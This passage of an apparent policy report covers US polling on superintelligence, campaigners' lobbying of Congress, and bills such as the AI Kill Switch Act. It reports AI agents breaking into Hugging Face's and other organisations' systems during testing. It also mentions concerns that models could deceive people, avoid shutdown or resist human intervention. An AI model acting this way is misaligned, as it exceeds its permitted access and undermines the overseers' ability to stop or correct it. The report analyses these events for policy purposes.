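| 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed controllable and safe; 16% normally or as fast as possible | Bryson Gillette |
| March 2026 | 6,594 Americans | Is AI advancing too fast? | 57% too fast; 26% right pace; 2% too slow; 15% not sure | Blue Rose Research |
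| May 2026 | US public | Is AI advancing too fast? | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation | AI Policy Institute |
| 10–11 June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban; 66% standards | AI Policy Institute |
| 10–11 June 2026 | The same voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree | AI Policy Institute |
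| Published 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support; 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people each in the US, Canada, UK, France, Spain and Germany | Pause AI to reduce risks, or continue for benefits? | Pause: 45% (Germany) to 51% (UK); continue: 31% to 40% | Irtafax, Digi24 |
| End of September 2026 | 1,000 US registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose | Mousicos |
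| Published October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

The summer's incidents did not obviously change opinion on how fast AI is moving. The share answering "too fast" was 57% in March, 71% in May and 64% in October. Blue Rose let people say they were not sure, and 15% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 67% thought AI was moving too fast, slightly more than in October.

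Fear of the worst outcomes may have grown. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, cited in FLI's summary, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Some of the increase is probably real, but "a potential threat to survival" is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, so it is easier to agree with.

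### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked two questions about the same temporary ban. It would stop developers from building systems more powerful than existing ones "for the time being", until research proved that such systems would be safe. In the first question, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but in the second, 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. The institute concluded that voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than calling for prohibition.

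That is probably right, although the standards on offer were generous. They included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, which is most of what supporters of a ban want. A voter who believed the law could guarantee this had little reason to prefer a ban, but a campaigner would object that nobody knows how to build such a guardrail for a superintelligence. The ban was also broader than the one campaigners ask for, because it would have covered new ordinary chatbots as well as superintelligence. The question therefore did not test a narrower ban against strict regulation.

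The 82% who agreed that companies should first demonstrate control were not offered an alternative. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and many of the same respondents chose standards over a ban a few questions later. These answers are compatible, because requiring proof of control sounds like safety regulation, even though it would amount to a ban if no company could meet the requirement. FLI's first condition is almost the same, so the 82% figure can be cited for reading the October statement as either a safety requirement or a ban.

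A "don't know" option lowers the figures on both sides. In the American part of Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Without the undecided, support for a pause rises to 61%. Only 16% of Trump's 2024 voters and 13% of Harris's were undecided, so the share must have been higher among people who voted for neither or did not vote. Pollsters who interview only likely voters miss many of these people, which may partly explain why Data for Progress found only 7% undecided.

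"Superintelligence" is also an unfamiliar word, so pollsters have to explain it, and respondents are partly reacting to the explanation. Bryson Gillette's explanation in 2025 was fairly balanced, but the firm also asked people to rate reasons for and against superhuman AI, and one of the reasons against was human extinction. If those ratings came before the main question, as the order of the report suggests, respondents had just been thinking about extinction when they answered it.

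Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people more relaxed about it. In Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do, 72% of the highest scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, against 49% of the lowest scorers. FLI presents this as a sign that informed people want tighter safeguards. But the test asked whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had heard the campaigners' warnings would score better. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, as were technology workers.

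Small changes in wording can change how optimistic the public appears about AI. In March, Blue Rose found 44% of Americans optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future development. Two months later, the Economist and YouGov asked about AI's effects on society and found 25% optimistic and 51% pessimistic. The age gap can also reverse between polls. The AI Policy Institute found that older voters were much more likely than younger ones to be more concerned than excited, while the Associated Press found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

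Slowing AI is usually more popular than stopping it. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People with this view could also support a superintelligence ban, since it would leave most AI alone, but campaigners can't assume that every worried respondent does.

### Party differences

Democrats and Republicans are close on general principles. In the June poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. In a Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

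The partisan gap widens when pollsters ask about the present situation. About three-quarters of Democrats told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Party loyalty probably explains part of this gap, since Republicans who answer "too little" are criticising their own party's administration.

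The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences in its survey "negligible" and put the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls. Its published results contain a larger gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing a ban over no regulation. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans favoured the Sanders–Casar proposal, even though the bill came from two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Trump's 2024 voters were more divided in Politico's poll, preferring a pause by 44% to 40%. Nearly half of them thought that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

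### Agreement and priority

Agreeing with a pollster is easy, and none of the figures above measures how many people would change their vote over superintelligence. About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents rated each goal separately, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without caring much about the issue themselves.

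When AI does become a voting issue, it is usually because of concerns more immediate than superintelligence. Gizmodo, citing Blue Rose's research, reported that AI was "quickly becoming an important issue for voters", who saw it as a threat to both the economy and society. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Quinnipiac found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

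Data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, have been more prominent in the 2026 campaigns. In June, 57% of likely voters preferred banning them locally to accepting them without AI rules. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. After the researchers' warnings in September, he called for a pause on AI models and data centres.

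Neither party has gained much from the subject yet. The Associated Press found 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few Americans thought either party would handle it better. A lawmaker who supports a prohibition can therefore cite a majority in favour of caution, but would probably lose few votes by staying silent.

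## How have campaigners tried to persuade the US Congress?

Few American voters choose a candidate because of superintelligence, so campaigners cannot count on elections to persuade Congress. ControlAI has relied on private meetings, mostly with congressional aides, and on messages from constituents who want a ban. FLI has paid for advertising and asked for safety rules milder than a ban.

### ControlAI's briefings

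ControlAI, which describes itself as strictly non-partisan, began its American work in mid-2025. Connor Leahy, its US director, leads that work. In a briefing, the group's staff explain what superintelligence is, why it could cause human extinction and how an enforceable international agreement might prevent it.

By June 2026 ControlAI claimed to have briefed "over 100" members of Congress and staff. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour had already reported briefings of 18 members in person and more than 90 congressional offices. The June total is probably the sum of these two figures, in which case about five in six of the briefings reached only aides. The 18 members are about 3% of the 535 who can vote.

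It is less clear how long this took. Miotti and colleagues attributed it to about one employee working for five months, while lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted the equivalent of 1.2 employees over about nine months. Miotti and colleagues say that with $50 million a year they would hire about 18 advocates for Congress, who could meet every member within three to six months. At the faster past rate, 18 advocates would need about eight months to meet all 535 members, and at the slower rate about a year and a half. At either rate the advocates could visit every office within the target time, and Miotti and colleagues concede that they might spend much of their time with staff.

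All of these figures come from ControlAI, and no independent count seems to exist. lgonza used ControlAI's data and belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. lgonza disclosed that ControlAI was able to comment on a draft before publication. Public lobbying reports would not be enough to confirm the figures, because federal law requires lobbyists to name the chambers they contacted but not the individual members.

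Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, and they admitted that these numbers came mostly from gut feeling. In the discussion under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader thought the odds far too high and asked to see a forecasting record. Another feared that the briefings would do harm, arguing that warnings about AI had led Elon Musk to help start OpenAI and that politicians who heard the same warnings would race to build AI for military and social control. Someone defending the plan replied that the founders of AI companies had carried on with their existing careers, whereas a democracy spreads decisions among many people, which favours caution.

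This second objection has some force in Washington, where ControlAI presents superintelligence as a threat to national security. The briefing has its intended effect only on people who believe both that the technology could overpower a government and that it would escape its owner's control. A senator who believes the first claim but doubts the second has a reason to want the United States to have the technology before other countries do.

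### Messages from constituents

ControlAI also runs online tools that help people write to their representatives in support of a law against superintelligence. By June 2026 it counted more than 195,000 messages from American constituents. Its earlier total of 160,000, for the period to January, combined messages to American and British lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues later reported more than 200,000, most of them in the United States. According to lgonza, British subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 by May, so the June figure could plausibly cover American messages alone. The figure is ControlAI's own count of messages sent through its tools, and only the offices that received them could confirm it.

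About 30,000 people sent the 195,000 messages, or between six and seven each. That is enough for each person to write to both of their senators and their representative about twice. If every message went to Congress, members received an average of about 360 each.

When ControlAI emails its supporters to ask them to act, about 2% do so. Its mailing list had more than 200,000 subscribers by May, about three-quarters of them American, so one email would prompt about 3,000 Americans to act, or seven for each House district, which an office could easily overlook. Miotti and colleagues propose growing the list to two million and concentrating on a few states, perhaps swing states, so that congressional staff and election campaigns notice.

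### Why is there no American statement?

In Britain, ControlAI's staff end briefings by asking lawmakers to support the campaign statement. ControlAI does not appear to have published a similar statement for members of Congress, or a list of American supporters. Miotti and colleagues hope instead that members of Congress will speak publicly about extinction risk and an international ban, that there will be hearings on both subjects, and that the government will take steps towards negotiations. ControlAI has not explained the difference, though Miotti and colleagues remark that competition for lawmakers' attention is fiercest in the United States.

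The US campaign has no public list of supporters in Congress, probably for several reasons. Most of the American briefings were with aides, who cannot sign for the members they work for. If half of the 18 members briefed had signed, as in Britain, the list would have had only nine names, which might have made the campaign look weak. Members of Congress also have an established way to support a cause by name, by cosponsoring a bill. ControlAI may have asked some of them for a commitment in private, but without a public list outsiders cannot tell how many of the 18 agreed with what they heard.

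### The draft bill

In September 2026 Miotti wrote that ControlAI had spent recent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including work for defence and economic competitiveness. He wanted the United States to combine it with bilateral agreements, backed by deterrence and by the West's control over the chips needed to train advanced models. Under this plan, a coalition of strong countries would stop anyone else from building superintelligence, without a global regulator. Republicans who dislike international agencies would probably find this easier to accept than a treaty body.

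Miotti did not name any of the offices, and ControlAI does not seem to have published the text, so outsiders cannot check whether it leaves ordinary AI unaffected. It is doubtful that ControlAI's British draft does. Miotti mentioned the Sanders–Casar bill in the same article but did not claim to have helped write it.

ControlAI has also supported a narrower measure, a bipartisan House bill for an AI "kill switch". Representative Ted Lieu's office listed it as a supporter along with the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. The switch is meant to prevent loss of control, which fits ControlAI's focus, but the bill's supporters want it for different reasons. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that reliable controls allow a technology to spread. ControlAI thinks that nobody could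 control a superintelligence, even with a kill switch.

By then, members worried about AI also had a milder option. Semafor reported on 10 September that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished bipartisan Senate draft. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he was working with his party's leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. A law limited to those risks would leave companies free to pursue superintelligence.

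### What other campaigners asked for

FLI took its case to voters with a campaign called Protect What's Human, which began on 9 February. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announced that it "could spend up to $8 million". This is FLI's own figure for the maximum, not a record of what it spent. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a six- to seven-figure sum for each state. All five were electing a senator that year, and several were considering new AI laws.

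The advertisements praised the people whose hands "built America". FLI's announcement focused on lost jobs and children harmed by chatbots, and its speakers included Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The campaign asked Congress and the states for safety rules but not for a ban on superintelligence. The National (2026) contrasted it with the White House's efforts to weaken state AI laws, so part of the campaign's purpose was to defend existing or forthcoming rules.

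FLI's next steps in Washington were similarly broad. When it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, it cited a poll in which 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The declaration's endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers (a large union) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. FLI then held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which it says more than 650 people attended. The short description of the assembly in Future of Life Institute's *Communications* does not mention any request to Congress.

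FLI made its clearest request to Congress after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It joined dozens of organisations in signing *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), a letter of 31 July from the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories asked Congress to investigate immediately, to examine whether AI testing needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight, and to preserve the states' power to go further. They did not ask for a prohibition or a pause, and ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did not sign.

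PauseAI wants a treaty that would restrict much more than superintelligence, and volunteers take some of its material to Congress. One volunteer, Torres, used resources from PauseAI and ControlAI to make a briefing paper and a one-page guide for meetings with congressional offices. The guide outlines a 30-minute conversation, with answers to common objections and advice drawn from "140+ congressional briefings", though Torres does not say who held them. If ControlAI did, it must have briefed some offices more than once.

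MIRI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a detailed proposal for a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without the risk of catastrophe, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Because the halt is conditional, it is closer to FLI's 2025 statement than to ControlAI's ban. It would also affect systems below superintelligence. MIRI's executives Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have reached a wider audience with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Miotti and colleagues admire the book but prefer briefings, because an organisation can hold more of them by hiring more staff.

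### The dispute over data centres

Campaigners also disagree about whether to ally with the movement against data centres. On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI and on its energy costs and environmental effects. Roll Call's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass under Republican control. A House version followed on 24 June, with at least eight Democratic cosponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

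Senator Bernie Sanders saw the moratorium on AI data centers partly as a way to slow AI. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office said that it would give democracy time to catch up. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text from his office, include FLI's 2023 pause letter and its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence as evidence. Ocasio-Cortez gave more immediate reasons for the moratorium, including surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

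*Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, supports a time-limited national halt so that states and local governments can write rules to protect residents. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the movement has succeeded mostly at the local level, but New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing environmental permits for data centres using 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature passed a longer halt, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a particular project.

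ControlAI refuses to join calls for a ban on new American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies unable to build in America would improve their algorithms, use their existing data centres or build abroad. As evidence, they cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. They also argue that Chinese companies would carry on, so the United States would give up economic and military strength without preventing superintelligence. They would restrict computing power only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. However, they think any country should ban superintelligence, even if it acts alone, since an uncontrollable system able to stage a coup would threaten the US government as much as the rest of humanity.

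The argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks. Cheaper training makes an old model easier to reproduce, but developers still need a lot of computing power to build a more capable one, and they would hardly spend so much on new data centres otherwise. A moratorium would probably slow them down somewhat. The point about other countries is stronger, although the bill was also a bargaining tool, since construction could resume once Congress regulated AI. ControlAI does not object in principle to controlling data centres. lgonza describes a British amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

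Campaigners also disagree about how to build a movement. Miotti and colleagues think a vague dislike of AI can do harm, because it leads politicians to adopt measures that do not restrict superintelligence. They cite environmentalists who, in their view, obstructed a remedy for climate change by opposing nuclear power. ControlAI's staff therefore count time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. Yet Miotti and colleagues also say governments will dismiss a demand that comes only from one small faction. FLI has gone further in finding partners, and signed the July letter alongside climate and local environmental groups, though that letter did not ask for a data-centre moratorium. ControlAI could gain activists and some Democratic votes by doing the same, but would risk losing the Republican offices to which it has shown its draft bill.

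## What have members of Congress said about losing control of AI?

Members of both parties have said publicly that people could lose control of AI. Before the summer of 2026, few did so, and most members who warned about advanced AI were worried about hostile people using it, especially Chinese hackers. After a run of incidents and a researcher's resignation, dozens of members called for new rules. The bipartisan bills would let the government stop a dangerous system, but only a few members have asked for a ban on superintelligence.

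### Early warnings, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read out Altman's 2015 remark about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everybody, intentionally or not. Two weeks later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and in July Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei.

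This led to little legislation. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023, but it never became law. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, formed a bipartisan working group. According to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), the group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but hardly anyone followed this up.

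Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised loss of control at a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. She asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced AI system and so create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, said he was working on a bill to make human-level AI follow human values and the law. The setting was unusual because competition with China is the most common argument against restricting AI.

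Three months later, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would oblige developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release, and to hand over code and training data on request. A new programme in the department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents, including loss of control. It would also have to work out whether systems could reach superintelligence and recommend ways to manage or prevent this, including nationalisation. A company that released a system without complying would pay $1 million a day.

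*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the superintelligence clause ominous and quoted Dean Ball, who described the bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball is right that a power of approval is a veto, but officials could use it only once a company had trained a model and wanted to release it, so it would not have stopped a system that escaped during the company's own tests. Hawley promoted the bill mainly as a defence of American jobs.

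Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, also talked about jobs that winter. In a CNN interview, reported in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, he called AI the most consequential technology in history and complained that Congress had not had "one single word of serious discussion" about it. That was an exaggeration, since Congress held hearings on AI in 2023.

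In December 2025, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat from New Hampshire and a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its AI to attack 30 organisations largely without human intervention. This was misuse rather than loss of control, because the AI was doing what the hackers wanted.

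### Spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company let only selected customers use it. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", and the discussion soon turned to Mythos and then to the survival of humanity. The fullest account is *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min.

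Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put guardrails in place and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force, which would also be a loss of control but not the kind that concerns campaigners.

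These were remarks, the easiest step a lawmaker can take, and Crane's was only a question. One panelist, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, replied "I don't think it's going to kill us" but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who opened the meeting, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked about AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. By November she was calling for a ban on superintelligence.

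On 13 May, 35 members of the House, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to Cairncross about Mythos. They included Lieu, Krishnamoorthi, California Democrat Ro Khanna and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) mostly concerns software flaws. The members wanted a plan for handling the large number of vulnerabilities that AI would discover, and early access to the strongest models for the people who defend computer networks. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

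Their sixth request comes closest to the campaigners' concerns. They wanted the government to monitor sudden jumps in AI capability, including in AI research, because models that help build their successors could shorten the time available to respond. This recursive self-improvement is a central step in the argument that people will lose control. But the emergencies the members wanted the government to plan for all involved people getting hold of a powerful model, through theft, unauthorised access, copying by a foreign competitor, or the release of a similar model without safeguards. They did not mention a model acting against its own developer, which happened two months later.

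Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to five senior officials on the same day. He commended their handling of the "novel security threats" from advanced AI and linked the issue to competition from China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). Republicans have generally found it easier to discuss advanced AI as a matter of national security.

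### Emergency powers instead of a ban

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the OpenAI incident and quotes Lieu's warning that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". Moran was more cautious, saying that AI would keep advancing, "and it should", as long as people kept the capability to control it.

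The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown, depending on how serious an incident was. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. Lieu's office says that no law now requires developers to keep a working ability to intervene, and that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

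The Frontier Act came out in the same month, but its main sponsors, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had been working on it since before the Hugging Face attack. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that they were about to release a draft. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the bill has four other cosponsors and would require audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess how companies respond to risks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties.

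Under either bill, a company could keep trying to build superintelligence until an official intervened. The Kill Switch Act applies to particular systems, while the Frontier Act would also let the government halt a company's development work, which is closer to what campaigners want. But both depend on somebody noticing the danger in time to act. Members of the House later complained that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, so a working switch would not have prevented the attack.

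Lieu's warning raises another difficulty, because a legal duty to keep a switch does not ensure that the switch will work if a system can resist human intervention. The duty's effect would depend largely on whether regulators required proof that the switch would work on future systems or accepted a demonstration on today's models. Leahy of ControlAI supported the bill but said that "more work is needed" on the risk of extinction.

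Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a milder measure on 9 September. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do.

### After Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Common Dreams reported.

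Two days later, Rozen reported for Reuters that more members had responded than to earlier warnings from company staff, including some who seldom took part in debates about AI. Democrats led the response, and fewer Republicans joined. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, called for new rules, as did Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona, two possible presidential candidates. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Moran and Hawley also responded, but they were already working on the subject. Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Blumenthal wrote to Altman about it.

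*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, said "dozens" of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals. Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called for urgent talks with China on safety. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the report, thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That may be true of most members, but senators had heard from Bengio and Russell three years earlier. Coxon had left his job over the danger and his warning went viral, and both probably mattered more than the novelty of what he said.

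Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, told CNN on 13 September that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said Congress should act so that companies slow down. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, includes both remarks and covers a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson organised by Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. The signatories wanted the House to stay in session until it passed bipartisan safeguards. They imagined children reading a "post-apocalyptic history" of why Congress slept.

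*Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) first reported this appeal on 11 September. Six days later, *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats, about a quarter of the House and half of its Democrats, had asked Johnson to cancel the recess. They wanted votes on safeguards such as kill switches and transparency rules, which a member could support without thinking extinction at all likely.

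In a smaller letter on 15 September, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and nine colleagues urged Johnson and Jeffries to take up AI legislation immediately. They described the summer's incidents as "warning shots" and added that Congress might not get another. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists seven Democratic and three Republican signatories. The Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. New voices came from both parties, but far more of them were Democrats.

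Casar called the situation an emergency and asked Congress to hold hearings. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment".

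### Why Republican leaders held back

Johnson gave his reasons in television interviews on 13 September. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports him saying that the United States cannot impose a moratorium because China would overtake it, that panic would not help, and that regulation could "smother American innovation". He was fine with the companies slowing down if they wanted to. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* gives another of his reasons, that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules.

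The argument about China applies to a moratorium, which Sanders wanted. It is much weaker against the measures Liccardo's group listed, since a company can keep a kill switch and submit to audits while developing AI as fast as before. One of those measures, a waiver of antitrust law, would also have made it easier for companies to slow down voluntarily. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* mentions that the proposed waiver would let them coordinate on safety standards. A single company can slow down without permission, but Amodei was proposing that companies do so together, and competitors who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law.

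Johnson's argument about expertise is stronger, because few members could write a technical standard for AI. Beyer's group still objected to leaving this to the companies, because the companies' testing was risky and they chose which incidents to report. Both the Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act would leave the technical judgements to federal departments, and the Frontier Act would also use independent auditors. Johnson also argued that Congress needed time to get the policy right. He then cancelled a day of votes and sent the House home early, until after the November elections. On 29 September he appeared at the White House with the heads of AI companies and, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

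Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has a less clear position. He called the danger "scary stuff" on the television programme *The View* and was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Thune and Klobuchar. He also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits, some with ties to Anthropic staff, that give to liberal causes and warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz can consistently believe that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon and suspect that the extinction campaign is partisan. His suspicion matters to campaigners because they need Republican members to trust the groups that brief them, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon's warning is true.

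According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. They were also discussing a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, and limits on enforcing state laws. Thune, unlike Johnson, thought Congress could set such guardrails without harming the country's position in the AI race. But the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

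### How members divide

The table sorts the members whose position is clearest. Some belong in more than one row.

| Position | Members | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control or extinction | Hawley (R), Crane (R), Blumenthal (D), Tokuda (D), Lieu (D), Gallego (D), Sanders (I) | The 2025 bill, questions at hearings and meetings, interviews; for Lieu, the 2023 statement as well |
| Supports emergency powers | Lieu (D), Moran (R), Trahan (D), Obernolte (R), Khanna (D) | Sponsorship of the Kill Switch Act or the Frontier Act; for Khanna, a public call for kill switches |
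| Supports a ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D), Ansari (D) | Sponsorship or public support of the ban bill |
| Doubts the warnings or the need for haste | Johnson (R), Cruz (R) | Interviews and social media posts |

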